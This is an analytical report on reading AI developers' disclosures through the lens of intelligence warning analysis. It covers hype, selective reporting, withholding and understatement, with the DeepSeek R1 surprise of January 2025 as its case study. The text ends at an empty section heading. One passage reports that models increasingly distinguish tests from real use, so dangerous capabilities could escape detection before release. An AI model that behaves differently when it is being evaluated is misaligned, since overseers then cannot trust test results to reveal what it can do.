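# Reading AI Developers' Disclosures: Hype, Selective Reporting and Silence as Obstacles to Early Warning

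## Warning analysis and what AI developers reveal

Warning analysis means judging from incomplete signs that an important development is coming, early enough for someone to act. Military intelligence services developed it to detect preparations for attack, and analysts now also apply it to technology, including artificial intelligence (AI). In AI, many of the signs come from the companies that build the most capable systems. Those companies decide, usually for commercial reasons, which test results to publish, which models to release and when to say nothing. An outside analyst has to work out what a company can do from material it wrote for other readers.

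### Indicators and warning judgements

Cynthia Grabo wrote *Warning Intelligence* (1987) after 30 years as a strategic warning analyst for the US Department of Defense. She traces warning as a specialised branch of intelligence to the late 1940s, and above all to the Soviet blockade of Berlin, when small groups of analysts began listing what a foreign power might do before going to war, such as mobilising troops or moving units forward. An indicator is an observable event, named in advance, that would make a given development more or less likely. When a listed event happens, Grabo calls it an indication. She thought the word a good choice because an indication, like a symptom, may or may not mean the disease is present.

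Analysts have begun to write similar lists for AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND, proposes two events that should make planners reconsider any belief that very general AI is far off: an AI system completing a software project of several weeks on its own, and AI systems taking over more than half of AI research. Outsiders can look for the first by giving a public model a long project. The second is much harder to see, because only the developer knows how much of its research its models do. Sarma and colleagues consider the automation of AI research the leading indicator most relevant to rapid gains, yet they expect companies to hesitate to share such figures for fear of competitors, regulators and bad publicity. They say inference from outside would be "far less reliable".

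Grabo insists that a warning judgement must be a statement of probability and must be addressed to someone who can act on it. Analysts cannot prove in advance that something will happen, so every warning is an estimate of likelihood, however they word it. Studies found that people disagreed considerably about what "probably" and "possibly" meant, even after they had spent a long time discussing the same evidence. Some intelligence officers tried to attach numbers to the words (60–90% for "probable", for example), but others resisted what they saw as false precision.

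Grabo treats it as an axiom that a warning is useless unless the analyst communicates it. The decision-maker has to receive it, know that it is a warning, and trust it enough to act. A monograph from the National Intelligence University (2024) likewise defines warning by the informed response it makes possible.

Grabo also distinguishes strategic warning, which comes early enough for countermeasures, from tactical warning, which comes when the attack is under way or about to begin. A company's announcement of a new AI model is closer to tactical warning, because the capability already exists and customers may have it the same day.

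### Signal and noise

A warning can be missed even when the information is available. The classic argument for this is Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor* (1962), a study of Japan's attack on the United States on December 7, 1941. American intelligence could read top-secret Japanese codes, and Washington could usually predict both Japan's diplomatic moves and its military deployments, but the attack on Hawaii still came as a surprise.

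Wohlstetter explains the failure by distinguishing signal from noise. Signal is information that bears on the development being watched, and noise is everything that hides or imitates that information. In 1941, the signals pointing to Hawaii were scattered across several government agencies and mixed with others that pointed to a Japanese advance southward or into Siberia. The introduction to Wohlstetter and Wohlstetter (2009), *Nuclear Heuristics*, a collection of writings by Roberta and her husband Albert, quotes her conclusion that the failure happened "because of a plethora of irrelevant" material.

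Messages that now look like plain warnings of an air attack on Pearl Harbor were ambiguous when they arrived, and some were inconsistent with such an attack. Wohlstetter found that each of the wrong interpretations had a good deal of evidence to support it at the time. Anyone who reviews an old warning judgement about AI has the same difficulty, because the one telling sentence in a technical paper is easy to pick out once the product has appeared. What analysts notice also depends on what they expect. In the foreword to Wohlstetter's book, the economist Thomas Schelling saw the danger in "a poverty of expectations", meaning a routine preoccupation with a few familiar threats.

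Grabo describes another kind of noise, false confirmation, in which the same information arrives from several sources that seem independent but all got it from one place. This is common in AI, where a test score in a company's announcement may reappear within hours in news stories, investors' notes and social media posts. An analyst who treats the announcement and these reports as separate sources counts the same figure several times.

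### Frontier developers and their models

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains general-purpose AI models at or near the limit of what the technology can do. Examples include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and China's DeepSeek. A general-purpose model can handle many kinds of task, such as writing text and computer code or answering scientific questions.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 experts helped to produce, explains how developers make these models. A model is a large network of simple processing units, and its weights, or parameters, are the strengths of the connections between them. During pre-training, the developer feeds the network enormous amounts of text, images or other data while an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce its errors. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training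 then refines the model for particular uses, for instance by rewarding correct answers in mathematics. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). For about a decade, most progress came from larger training runs, so outsiders who could estimate a company's training compute could roughly predict how good its models would be. Training compute has become a less dependable guide because, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, improvements increasingly come from post-training and from letting models use more computing power when they answer.

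Developers train reasoning models to work through intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before giving a final answer. A reasoning model needs more computing power per question than an ordinary model, and it does better on hard problems in mathematics, science and programming. Its test score therefore depends partly on how much computing power the developer allowed for each answer, which a reader of the score may not know.

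Developers also differ in how they let people use their models. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and test. With a closed model, the company keeps the weights, and outsiders send questions through a website or programming interface. An internal model is one that a developer has trained or uses but has not released. In 2025, for example, an unreleased experimental model from OpenAI solved International Mathematical Olympiad problems at gold-medal level. Outsiders could read about it but not try it. The internal-public gap is the difference, in months or in capability, between a developer's best internal model and its best public one.

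Most comparisons between AI models rely on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks used to score them. Sarma and colleagues report that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, meaning that the best models come so close to the maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them. Benchmarks can also be contaminated: if the test questions were in a model's training data, a high score may reflect memory more than ability. Even without contamination, performance on tests before release does not reliably predict a model's usefulness or risk in practice, a problem the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the "evaluation gap".

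### What developers publish

A frontier developer usually releases several kinds of material around a new model, each with its own main readers.

| Disclosure | What it contains | Main readers | What an outsider can do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch post | The announcement of a model, with its most impressive results and examples | Customers, investors, journalists | Compare the claims with the model, once it is available |
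| Benchmark table | Scores on tests that the developer chose, often beside rivals' scores | Customers, researchers, investors | Repeat the public tests, if the developer describes its settings |
| System card | The developer's own report on a model's abilities and risks | Regulators, safety researchers, large customers | Look for weaknesses and caveats that the launch post omits |
| Technical paper | An account, often partial, of how the developer built the model | Researchers, possible recruits | Judge whether the methods could explain the results |
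| Prices | What customers pay to use the model | Customers | Make a rough guess at running costs, allowing for sales at a loss |
| Model weights | The trained parameters, if the model is open-weight | Programmers, researchers, other companies | Run and test the model directly |

These materials deserve different amounts of trust. A developer may lose nothing by making a false claim in a launch post, whereas published weights let any competent outsider check what the model does.

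System cards also need careful reading because a hurried reader can easily mistake a statement about a test's limits for a finding about the model. During 2025, several companies released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models might help novices develop biological weapons. That is a weaker claim than saying the tests found that the models give such help.

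### How this noise differs from wartime deception

In war, much of the noise is deliberate and aimed at the enemy's analysts. Grabo describes simple tricks that have worked repeatedly, such as calling troop movements exercises or offering to negotiate on the eve of an attack. The victim of a successful deception may never realise it took place.

AI developers' public statements are mostly meant to attract customers, investors and talented researchers, discourage rivals and reassure regulators. Warning analysts who read the same material are misled as a side effect. The Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the AI hype*, a primer for policymakers from early 2025, describes "AI washing", in which businesses with little or no connection to AI present themselves as AI companies because investors reward it. Scientific institutions have similar habits. Langan Riekhof and Lin (2026) observe in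 *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise* that a fair number of widely publicised "revolutionary breakthroughs" do not survive independent testing.

The spread of civilian nuclear technology is a closer precedent than Pearl Harbor. Albert Wohlstetter, Gregory Jones and Roberta Wohlstetter discussed it in a 1979 essay reprinted in *Nuclear Heuristics*. India planned from the 1950s to separate plutonium and store it as fuel for a future generation of power reactors. The economic case was poor, since the plutonium would have sat idle for decades, but Canada and the United States had similar long-range plans, so India's looked normal. The same plutonium brought India close to a nuclear explosive, which it later tested. In the essay's terms, civilian projects undertaken for prestige had added noise that made a military signal harder to detect. Jones and the Wohlstetters also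 point out that ambiguity was politically useful to governments that had not decided whether they wanted a bomb. AI developers may similarly find it convenient to be vague.

An analyst reading a developer's announcement usually learns more by asking which reader the company had in mind and what it hoped that reader would do than by asking what the company wants him to believe, as he would with an enemy. Checking whether each statement is true is necessary but not enough, since a misleading announcement can consist entirely of true statements. Surprise may not require concealment. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, it shocked American policymakers but not most AI researchers, who, according to Langan Riekhof and Lin, had a more accurate picture of China's progress.

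Developers do still deceive deliberately, or at least have a motive to. Rivals and governments read their disclosures, and a developer may engage in capability signaling, which means saying or doing something to change what those readers think the developer can do.

### Four distortions

Developers' disclosures can mislead through exaggeration, selection, withholding or understatement. Exaggeration, or hype, is claiming more than the evidence supports, whether or not the people making the claim believe it. A claim can be exaggerated even if the number behind it is accurate. The Centre for Future Generations cites OpenAI's GPT-4, which scored highly on bar exams. Critics replied that the questions had probably been in the model's training data, and that lawyers' work does not consist of answering exam questions. The second criticism would hold even if the questions had not been in the training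 data, because the exaggeration lies in inferring from the exam scores that the model could do a lawyer's job.

Selection means publishing only the true information that gives the impression the developer wants. Suppose a developer runs twelve benchmarks, finds that its model beats a rival on seven, and publishes only those seven results. Every figure is correct, but the reader comes away believing that the model beat its rival on every benchmark the developer ran.

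A company may withhold information entirely, saying nothing about an internal model, the amount of compute it used, or a test that went badly. The motive is often ordinary trade secrecy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists the incentive to keep important information proprietary among the main obstacles to managing AI risks.

Understatement leads outsiders to underestimate a developer's capabilities, computing power or costs. A company might do this to avoid regulators' attention, avoid alarming rivals, or look efficient. Understatement can also be accidental. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that models now more often distinguish between a test and real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. A developer could then understate its models' capabilities even if it published its test results in good faith.

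Exaggeration and selective reporting generally raise an outsider's estimate of a developer's capabilities, while withholding and understatement lower it. Applying a fixed discount to everything developers say is therefore a bad rule, because it worsens the underestimates while correcting the overestimates. A single launch can cause both errors. If a company publishes flattering scores for its new public model and does not mention a stronger internal one, readers will overestimate the public model and underestimate the company's capabilities.

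### False alarms and missed warnings

An analyst who takes marketing at face value may raise a false alarm, while one who dismisses a real advance as marketing may fail to give a warning that others need. Policymakers face the same risks in what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the "evidence dilemma". They may entrench measures that do not work if they act too early, and may leave society exposed if they wait for conclusive evidence.

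A false alarm first harms those who act on it. Grabo reminds analysts that mobilising an army is expensive, frightens the public, and may provoke the attack it was meant to deter. The AI equivalents include wasted public money, rules that burden companies for no benefit, and perhaps a government that speeds up its own programme because it wrongly thinks a rival is ahead. A false alarm later harms those who rely on the next warning, which is less likely to be believed. Hitler repeatedly postponed his attack on Western Europe in the early months of the Second World War, and each postponement made the warnings look wrong, although some had been correct when issued. When the attack came on May 10, 1940, the French and the Dutch had not alerted their forces. False alarms had also made America less vigilant before Pearl Harbor, according to History News Network's *Roberta Wohlstetter*.

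A missed warning mainly harms people who had no part in the judgement: officials who lose time to prepare, safety researchers who have to catch up, and the public. There is some evidence that AI experts have leaned towards this error. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reviews forecasts of benchmark results and finds that progress exceeded forecasters' expectations, and exceeded AI experts' expectations by even more. On FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems released in November 2024, the best score rose from 2% to 25% within months. The 25% was OpenAI's own figure for its o3 model, so it needed checking like any other developer's claim. Experts' longer-term forecasts have also shifted towards faster progress. Sarma and colleagues cite two surveys, a year apart, in which the median date for machines outperforming humans at every task moved 13 years closer, to 2047. The change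 suggests that many experts had come to think the earlier forecast was wrong, though it does not show that it was.

Ikani (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, argues for placing warnings on a spectrum from success to failure. An analyst might, for instance, be right about a development but wrong by a year about its date. A warning can also fail at different points. *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* describes a chain, taken from the strategist Thomas Mahnken, that runs from an event, which intelligence services may or may not observe, through the analysts to the people with authority to decide. An outsider who reads a system card correctly but cannot persuade anyone has not delivered a warning.

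How probable a development must be before it justifies action depends on how the cost of acting compares with the loss it would prevent. Suppose a precaution costs 1 unit and would prevent a loss of 20. It is worth taking if the probability of the loss is above 5%, because the expected loss is then greater than 1 unit. If the precaution costs 10 units, the threshold rises to 50%. A judgement of 10% would thus justify the first precaution but not the second. Grabo makes the same point about Pearl Harbor. If analysts had judged in early December 1941 that there was even a 10% chance of an attack there, she argues, the Navy would probably have dispersed the fleet. But she also warns that an analyst who always reported the worst case would be crying wolf and would soon lose all credibility.

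## How DeepSeek's R1 model surprised the West in January 2025

DeepSeek is an AI company in Hangzhou that grew out of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund. On January 20, 2025, it released R1, an open-weight reasoning model that scored about as well as OpenAI's o1 on several tests of mathematics and programming. American technology shares fell sharply a week later. Many commentators called the release a "Sputnik moment" for AI, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek* (2025), a collection of its fellows' reactions. Yet most of what shocked people had been public for weeks, and some of it for more than a year.

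### What was public, and when

- May 23, 2023: The Chinese business publication Waves printed an interview with Liang Wenfeng, the founder of both companies. Yu (2023), in *The Madness of High-Flyer*, reported that the fund had about 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips, graphics processing units (GPUs) of the kind that train AI models. Perhaps five companies in China had that many GPUs. Liang said that DeepSeek aimed to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly human abilities across most tasks, and planned to share most of its results.
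- May 2024: DeepSeek released V2, an open-weight language model. It charged 1 yuan per million tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), about one-seventieth of the price of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. ByteDance, Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent cut their own prices in response. On May 13, Clark (2024), in *Import AI 372*, a newsletter on AI research, called V2 "surprisingly powerful".
- July 17, 2024: Waves published a second interview. Liang said that money had never been DeepSeek's problem, but that bans on shipments of advanced chips were.
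- November 20, 2024: DeepSeek put R1-Lite-Preview, a trial version of its reasoning model, on its website. It was about as good at mathematics as o1-preview, which OpenAI had released in September. DeepSeek promised to publish the weights later.
- December 25 and 26, 2024: DeepSeek released the weights of V3, the model on which it built R1, and then a paper, the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), which put the cost of training at $5.576 million. The programmer Simon Willison, in *DeepSeek_V3.pdf*, reported the figure on his blog the same day and thought it by far the most interesting detail.
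- January 20, 2025: DeepSeek released R1 and its weights. A free chatbot app brought the company's models to the general public the same month.
- January 27, 2025: Nvidia lost about $589 billion in market value in one day. Its shares rose by about 9% the next day, as Mok, in *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock*, records, which still left them roughly a tenth below their earlier price.

DeepSeek's cost figure had been public for 32 days when Nvidia's shares fell. An analyst who issued a warning after trying R1-Lite-Preview would have given 68 days' notice that a Chinese company had nearly caught up with OpenAI's public reasoning model. The analyst could hardly have predicted the fall in Nvidia's shares, because that depended on what investors had not read.

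### Who noticed early

A few Western specialists had followed DeepSeek closely. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, predicted in his May 2024 newsletter that Chinese AI models would become as familiar as Chinese electric cars and drones. The chief analyst of SemiAnalysis, a chip and AI research firm, thought the V2 paper might be the best of the year, according to the July interview. The newsletter ChinaTalk published an English translation of that interview, *Deepseek*, which introduced the company as "the Chinese AI lab to watch". The translation was in circulation by December 31, 2024, when the Western technology blog ArnoldIT commented on it in a sceptically titled post, *Chinese AI Lab Deepseek Grinds Ahead…Allegedly* (2024).

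These observers had different expectations. Clark's surprise at V2 suggests he had previously thought less of Chinese models. Some people who followed AI research had believed Chinese companies were at least a year behind, and R1-Lite-Preview left them unsure what to think. Others, who had put the lag at six to twelve months, were calmer because o1-preview was already more than two months old and OpenAI was known to have something better.

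The second group was about right. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote after the crash that DeepSeek had come close to the performance of American models 7–10 months older, at much lower cost, according to Maginative's *Anthropic's CEO Defends U.S. Export Controls, Calls DeepSeek's Advances "Expected"*. Amodei was a competitor arguing for tighter controls on chip sales to China, so he had some reason to play DeepSeek down. But his estimate matches what calmer observers had believed in November, before the crash.

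### The $5.576 million figure

DeepSeek estimated that training V3 cost $5.576 million by multiplying 2.788 million GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour) by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. Pre-training took 2.664 million of those hours, teaching the model to handle longer documents took 119,000, and post-training took 5,000. The chips were H800s, a version of Nvidia's H100 with slower connections between chips, which Nvidia designed for China to comply with American export rules. DeepSeek mostly runs its own data centres, so the total is an estimate of what renting the chips would have cost, not what the company paid.

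In the next sentence of the paper, DeepSeek said that the figure covered only the official training of V3 and left out earlier research and experiments. Liang had told Waves in 2023 that copying an existing model takes only a few attempts, while research requires many experiments and comparisons, and therefore much more computing power.

Many accounts left out this qualification. On January 29, Fortune (2025) described a claim that DeepSeek had built its latest model in two months for under $6 million. This treated the cost of one training run as the cost of creating a model, and readers who had just heard of R1 would naturally assume the figure referred to R1. PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* reports that Bank of America called the $5.58 million claim "misleading" because it omitted the cost of research. DeepSeek had pointed out that omission itself. Mok's criticism is fairer. He found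 no substantive evidence against the number, but he thought DeepSeek had chosen an accounting method that made it look as economical as possible. This is mild selective disclosure, since the company stated what it had left out.

Other figures soon circulated beside the first. The largest came from SemiAnalysis. In *DeepSeek Debates*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) estimated DeepSeek and High-Flyer's total spending on computing. The smallest came from DeepSeek in September 2025, when *Nature* published its peer-reviewed paper on R1, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), with the model's training cost in a supplement. A longer version of the paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), includes the same cost breakdown.

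| Amount | What it covers | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| $294,000 | The extra training that turned V3's base model into R1 | *DeepSeek-R1* |
| $5.576 million | The final training of V3, at rental prices | *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* |
| About $944 million | Operating the companies' computer clusters | Estimate by Patel and colleagues |
| About $1.6 billion | Buying the servers | Estimate by Patel and colleagues |

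The largest and smallest amounts differ by a factor of more than 5,000, but they do not contradict each other because they cover different things. The $1.6 billion is the value of all the servers, which hold about 50,000 chips that the two companies share for trading, research, training and answering customers' questions. V3's training cost covers only the use of 2,048 chips, about 4% of that number, for less than two months.

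The $294,000 figure is just as narrow. DeepSeek used 512 H800s for about 198 hours to train R1-Zero, an experimental version that learned to reason by trial and error, and then for about 80 hours to train R1 itself. Preparing training examples took another 5,000 GPU-hours, for a total of 147,000, again at $2 each. Adding V3's cost brings the final training runs to about $5.87 million. The subheading of Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* gave the cost of making the model as $300,000, though the article explained that this came on top of about $6 million for the base model.

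### Checking the figure with arithmetic

An outsider can test whether 2.788 million GPU-hours would have been enough. Training a model of this type takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token of text: two when the model makes a prediction, and four when the training algorithm works out how to adjust the parameters. V3 has 671 billion parameters, but it is a "mixture of experts", a design that uses only some of them at a time, in this case 37 billion for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The training compute was therefore about

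6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

An H800 can perform at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the 16-bit format common in AI training. 2.788 million hours is about 10¹⁰ seconds, so the chips could have delivered about 10²⁵ FLOP at their peak. V3 needed roughly a third of that, which is normal for a large training run. DeepSeek did much of the work in an 8-bit format, in which the chips are about twice as fast, and V3 needed only about a sixth of the 8-bit peak.

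The claim would have failed this test if V3 had used all 671 billion parameters for every token. Training would then have needed about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, six times what the chips could deliver in 16-bit format and three times what they could in 8-bit.

Meta's published figures for its open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B provide a second check. Willison noted that Meta had used 30.84 million GPU-hours and about 15 trillion tokens. Llama uses all of its 405 billion parameters for each token, so the same formula gives about 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is 11 times V3's training compute, and Meta used 11 times as many GPU-hours, so DeepSeek got about as much useful arithmetic from each GPU-hour as Meta did. Most of DeepSeek's saving came from a design that needed less arithmetic, and its publicly available paper described that design.

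*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses different formulas and arrives at 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and about 2.5 million GPU-hours, within about 10% of what DeepSeek reported.

All three calculations rely partly on figures reported by DeepSeek. Outsiders can count the parameters in the published weights, but only the company knows how many tokens it used and how long its chips ran. The arithmetic makes the claim credible but doesn't prove it, and it doesn't show how much DeepSeek spent on failed experiments.

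### Did DeepSeek hide its chips?

One explanation for the surprise is that DeepSeek concealed its access to advanced chips. Rush Doshi of the Council on Foreign Relations described a camp of "downplayers", who believed that the company relied on a secret supply. Export controls gave DeepSeek a reason to keep quiet about any chips it should not have had. In June 2025, US officials told Reuters that it had "large volumes" of H100s bought after the United States banned their sale to China. Nvidia, which had an interest in the matter because it sells the chips, replied that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s. A later Reuters account, carried by CTV News, did not resolve the dispute.

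The best-known estimate of DeepSeek's GPU holdings is weaker than its frequent repetition suggests. ChinaTalk reported in late 2024 that Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis guessed DeepSeek had more than 50,000 "Hopper" GPUs, the generation of Nvidia chips that includes the H100, the H800 and the less powerful H20. In January, Patel and colleagues specified that only about 10,000 were H800s and about 10,000 were H100s, and complained that others had turned the estimate into 50,000 H100s. Mok then wrote of 50,000 H800s. NSDPI (2025), a policy paper from the University of Virginia, cited Mok and called the reports unsubstantiated. This looks like the false confirmation that Grabo warned about, with one firm's estimate repeated in several forms.

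The first R1 paper omitted how much compute the reasoning training had used. Patel and colleagues also inferred that the true amount would have shown that DeepSeek had more GPUs than it let on. In September, DeepSeek reported using 512 chips for less than two weeks, a quarter of the cluster it had already described in the V3 paper. This figure is DeepSeek's own and excludes experiments, but if it is even roughly right, DeepSeek was not hiding a giant training run when it left the figure out in January.

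According to Reuters, DeepSeek also acknowledged for the first time in the September supplement that it owned A100s. The 2023 profile had already reported that High-Flyer had about 10,000 of them.

In January, some OpenAI researchers reportedly believed that DeepSeek had copied abilities from OpenAI's models by training R1 on their output. DeepSeek told *Nature*'s reviewers that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI, though its base model had probably absorbed some AI-written text from the web. One of the reviewers, Lewis Tunstall of the AI company Hugging Face, could not rule out such copying. But he thought other laboratories' later attempts to reproduce DeepSeek's method showed that it could work without it.

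DeepSeek may have made R1 look cheaper than it was by concealing information, but concealment cannot explain why people were surprised that a Chinese company could build such a model at all. If DeepSeek had more chips than it admitted, its achievement was less remarkable, and full disclosure would have reassured Nvidia's shareholders.

### American developers' silence about their own costs

A second explanation blames US developers for disclosing too little about their own costs. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said in 2023 that training its foundation models cost "much more" than $100 million, but he gave no breakdown, according to TechSpot's *In rare disclosure, DeepSeek claims R1 model training cost just $294K*. Readers in January 2025 compared DeepSeek's $6 million with OpenAI's $100 million without knowing whether the two figures covered the same costs. TBPN Digest's *RAND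 researcher on DeepSeek's real lesson, export control failures* (2025) summarises a RAND researcher's argument that this missing context caused much of the shock.

On January 29, two days after the crash, Amodei revealed that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's" to train, a detail Willison had not seen anywhere before. It made DeepSeek's figure look much less strange. Patel and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls fourfold each year. At that rate, if Sonnet cost $20–30 million and was 9–12 months old, matching it should have cost about $5–11 million by then. V3's $5.6 million is near the bottom of that range, and Amodei considered Sonnet the better model. He called V3 an expected point on a curve of falling costs.

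The secrecy was not complete, however, since Meta had published the GPU-hours used to train Llama. At $2 an hour, they come to about $62 million. This is reasonably comparable to DeepSeek's $5.576 million because both figures cover training runs and exclude research. Willison compared the two models' GPU-hours on December 26. American secrecy helps explain why investors misread DeepSeek's cost figure, but not why they took a month to notice it.

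### Inattention and low expectations

The evidence best supports the third explanation, that most people in the West were not paying attention to DeepSeek and did not expect much from a Chinese laboratory. Following the company would not have taken long. Liang had given only two media interviews, both to Waves, according to the Reuters report *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation*, published by Fidelity. In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, Zegart and Johnston (2025) count five DeepSeek research papers between January 2024 and February 2025.

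Those papers also named DeepSeek's researchers. The first listed 86 authors, and the V3 paper listed 197. Zegart and Johnston traced the careers of 201 of the researchers and found that more than half had studied or worked only at Chinese institutions. They also found that the 31 people who had contributed to all five papers had solid publication records, contrary to press accounts of a team of novices. An analyst could have started the same work in early 2024 and watched the team grow.

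A comparison with Google suggests that R1 caused panic partly because its developer was Chinese. About a month before R1, Google had released Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, a reasoning model that cost less to use and beat R1 on the three benchmarks for which Google gave results. It caused no panic, and Patel and colleagues suggested that this was partly because Google marketed it poorly and partly because R1 was "a Chinese surprise". In July 2024, Liang had similarly said that V2's innovations were quite ordinary by American standards, and that they surprised Silicon Valley because they came from a Chinese company, when most Chinese companies were used to following others.

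Other differences from Google's case help to explain the size of the reaction to R1. Its weights were open, DeepSeek had published a striking cost figure, and R1 was the first reasoning model many people had tried, because OpenAI charged a subscription for its own. R1 also came out in the first week of Donald Trump's second term, when Washington was unusually alert to news about China.

It is hard to say how much of the inattention was prejudice. It was reasonable, and roughly correct, to believe that Chinese laboratories were six to twelve months behind. The belief that they could only copy was harder to defend after May 2024, when DeepSeek's V2 model introduced a new way to reduce the memory a model needs, which American specialists admired. People who thought Chinese laboratories could only copy had little reason to read DeepSeek's papers, an example of what Schelling, writing about Pearl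 Harbor, called a "poverty of expectations".

### What US intelligence knew

It is not publicly known whether American intelligence agencies were surprised. *Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the 'DeepSeek Surprise'*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, points out that much of the agencies' work is classified and mentions reports that some Pentagon employees were using DeepSeek's chatbot as early as the fall of 2024. It also argues that analysts who followed Chinese AI policy had reason to watch Hangzhou, where the city government offered developers up to 250 million yuan (about $34 million) a year towards computing power.

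Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations nevertheless said they were surprised. The article infers that the agencies did not get beyond initial research and gave no warning of what DeepSeek had achieved. That is possible, but officials would have been just as surprised if analysts had written a warning that nobody senior read or believed. Roberta Wohlstetter could reconstruct what Washington knew before Pearl Harbor because Congress had investigated the attack and published the evidence, but no comparable record exists for DeepSeek.

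## Judging a statement by what it costs the developer to make it

Outsiders could test DeepSeek's V3 model themselves once they had its weights, but they had to take the company's word for how long its chips had run. An analyst can sort the statements in any announcement by how hard each one would have been to fake.

Economists have studied this problem since the 1970s, usually with sellers, job applicants or company managers in the developer's place. In their models, a sender knows something a receiver does not, and the receiver acts on what the sender says or does. How much the receiver can learn depends on whether the sender can lie and what the sender would lose by lying.

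### Cheap talk

A statement is cheap talk if the person making it loses nothing when it is false. Suppose a chief executive predicts that her company's models will do most office work within two years. Nobody can check the forecast today, and if it fails she can blame regulation or a shortage of chips.

Crawford and Sobel (1982) showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* that a sender whose interests differ somewhat from the receiver's can credibly convey only a rough range in which the truth lies. Suppose a developer's quality can be anything from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely, and the developer wants outsiders to rate it 10 points too high. If outsiders believed precise figures, every developer would add 10 points, so outsiders cannot believe them. But they can believe a developer that says only "below 30" or "above 30". They then rate the low group at 15 and the high group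 at 65, the midpoints of the two ranges. A developer at exactly 30 would like a rating of 40, which is 25 points from both 15 and 65, so it is indifferent between the two messages. Developers below 30 prefer the lower rating and those above 30 prefer the higher one, so all of them tell the truth. Dividing the scale into three or more ranges would not work, and if developers wanted to exaggerate by 25 points or more, they could credibly convey nothing.

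Many developers want the highest rating they can get, whatever the truth. If a phrase raised a developer's rating, every developer would put it in their announcements, and it would carry no information. Readers should therefore neither raise nor lower their estimates when they see such a phrase, because it is not evidence either way.

Cheap talk is more useful when both sides want the same thing. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes on the subject, it can reveal everything if their interests coincide and nothing if they are directly opposed. A developer has little reason to mislead paying customers about how long a document its model can read, because they would quickly find out. It has more reason to mislead investors about next year's model.

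Critics have also treated AI companies' warnings of danger as talk that requires no sacrifice. The Star's *OpenAI, Anthropic warn of AI dangers* (2026) noted that both companies had just filed preliminary applications to sell shares to the public. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's top AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering" to bring in regulation that would sideline competitors, while the Stop AI movement called the companies' safety commitments empty words. These are reasons to give the companies' statements little weight, but they are not evidence about whether the danger is real.

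### Costly signals

A costly signal is an act that would be too expensive or risky for a developer that lacked the capability in question. The idea comes from Michael Spence's 1973 economics article *Job Market Signaling*. Employers cannot see an applicant's ability, but a degree can show it, even if the course taught nothing useful. This works if less able people find studying so much harder that a higher salary would not be worth the effort.

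A multi-year computing contract can work the same way. Suppose a developer agrees to pay $10 billion for computing power over five years. The computing will bring in $15 billion if its models are strong, but only $4 billion if they are weak. Suppose also that signing earns the developer a reputation for strength worth $3 billion, perhaps through a higher share price. A strong developer then gains $8 billion by signing, while a weak one loses $3 billion, so only strong developers sign. But if the reputation were worth $7 billion, a weak developer would gain $1 billion by signing too, and the contract would no longer distinguish strong developers from weak ones.

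The size of a contract is a poor guide to its value as evidence. An analyst needs to know what a weak developer would lose by signing it, and what it would gain if the contract made people think it was strong. The loss is smaller if the developer can cancel the contract or if the supplier has lent it the money. Securities filings sometimes disclose these terms.

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, distinguish four kinds of costly signal. They are interested in how the United States could reassure rival countries that it would not use powerful AI against them, but the same classification fits companies:

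- Sunk costs are paid at the start and cannot be recovered, like the cost of a failed training run.
- Installment costs continue into the future, like the yearly payments on a computing contract.
- Reducible costs are paid at the start but can be partly recovered if things go well, like the price of a data centre that later earns money from customers.
- Tying hands means making a promise that would be expensive to break. A company that publicly commits to a release date pays nothing if it meets the date, but embarrasses itself if it does not.

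Patell and Guest also give two reasons why such signals may weaken. A cost that seems large today may be trivial to a government that expects AI to make it far richer or more powerful. The sender may also change, because new people take charge or the same people change their minds. Both problems apply to AI companies. A safety pledge backed by a $100 million penalty is a strong signal from a company worth $1 billion but a weak one from a company that expects to be worth $1 trillion, and the next chief executive may not care about the pledge.

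Individuals can also send costly signals. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who wrote that racing ahead at all costs "seems absurd" given the stakes. It also reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, was leaving the company. Coxon's resignation is better evidence of sincerity because he gave up a job, while Pachocki gave up little by making his remark. A sincere person can still be wrong.

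### Verifiable disclosure

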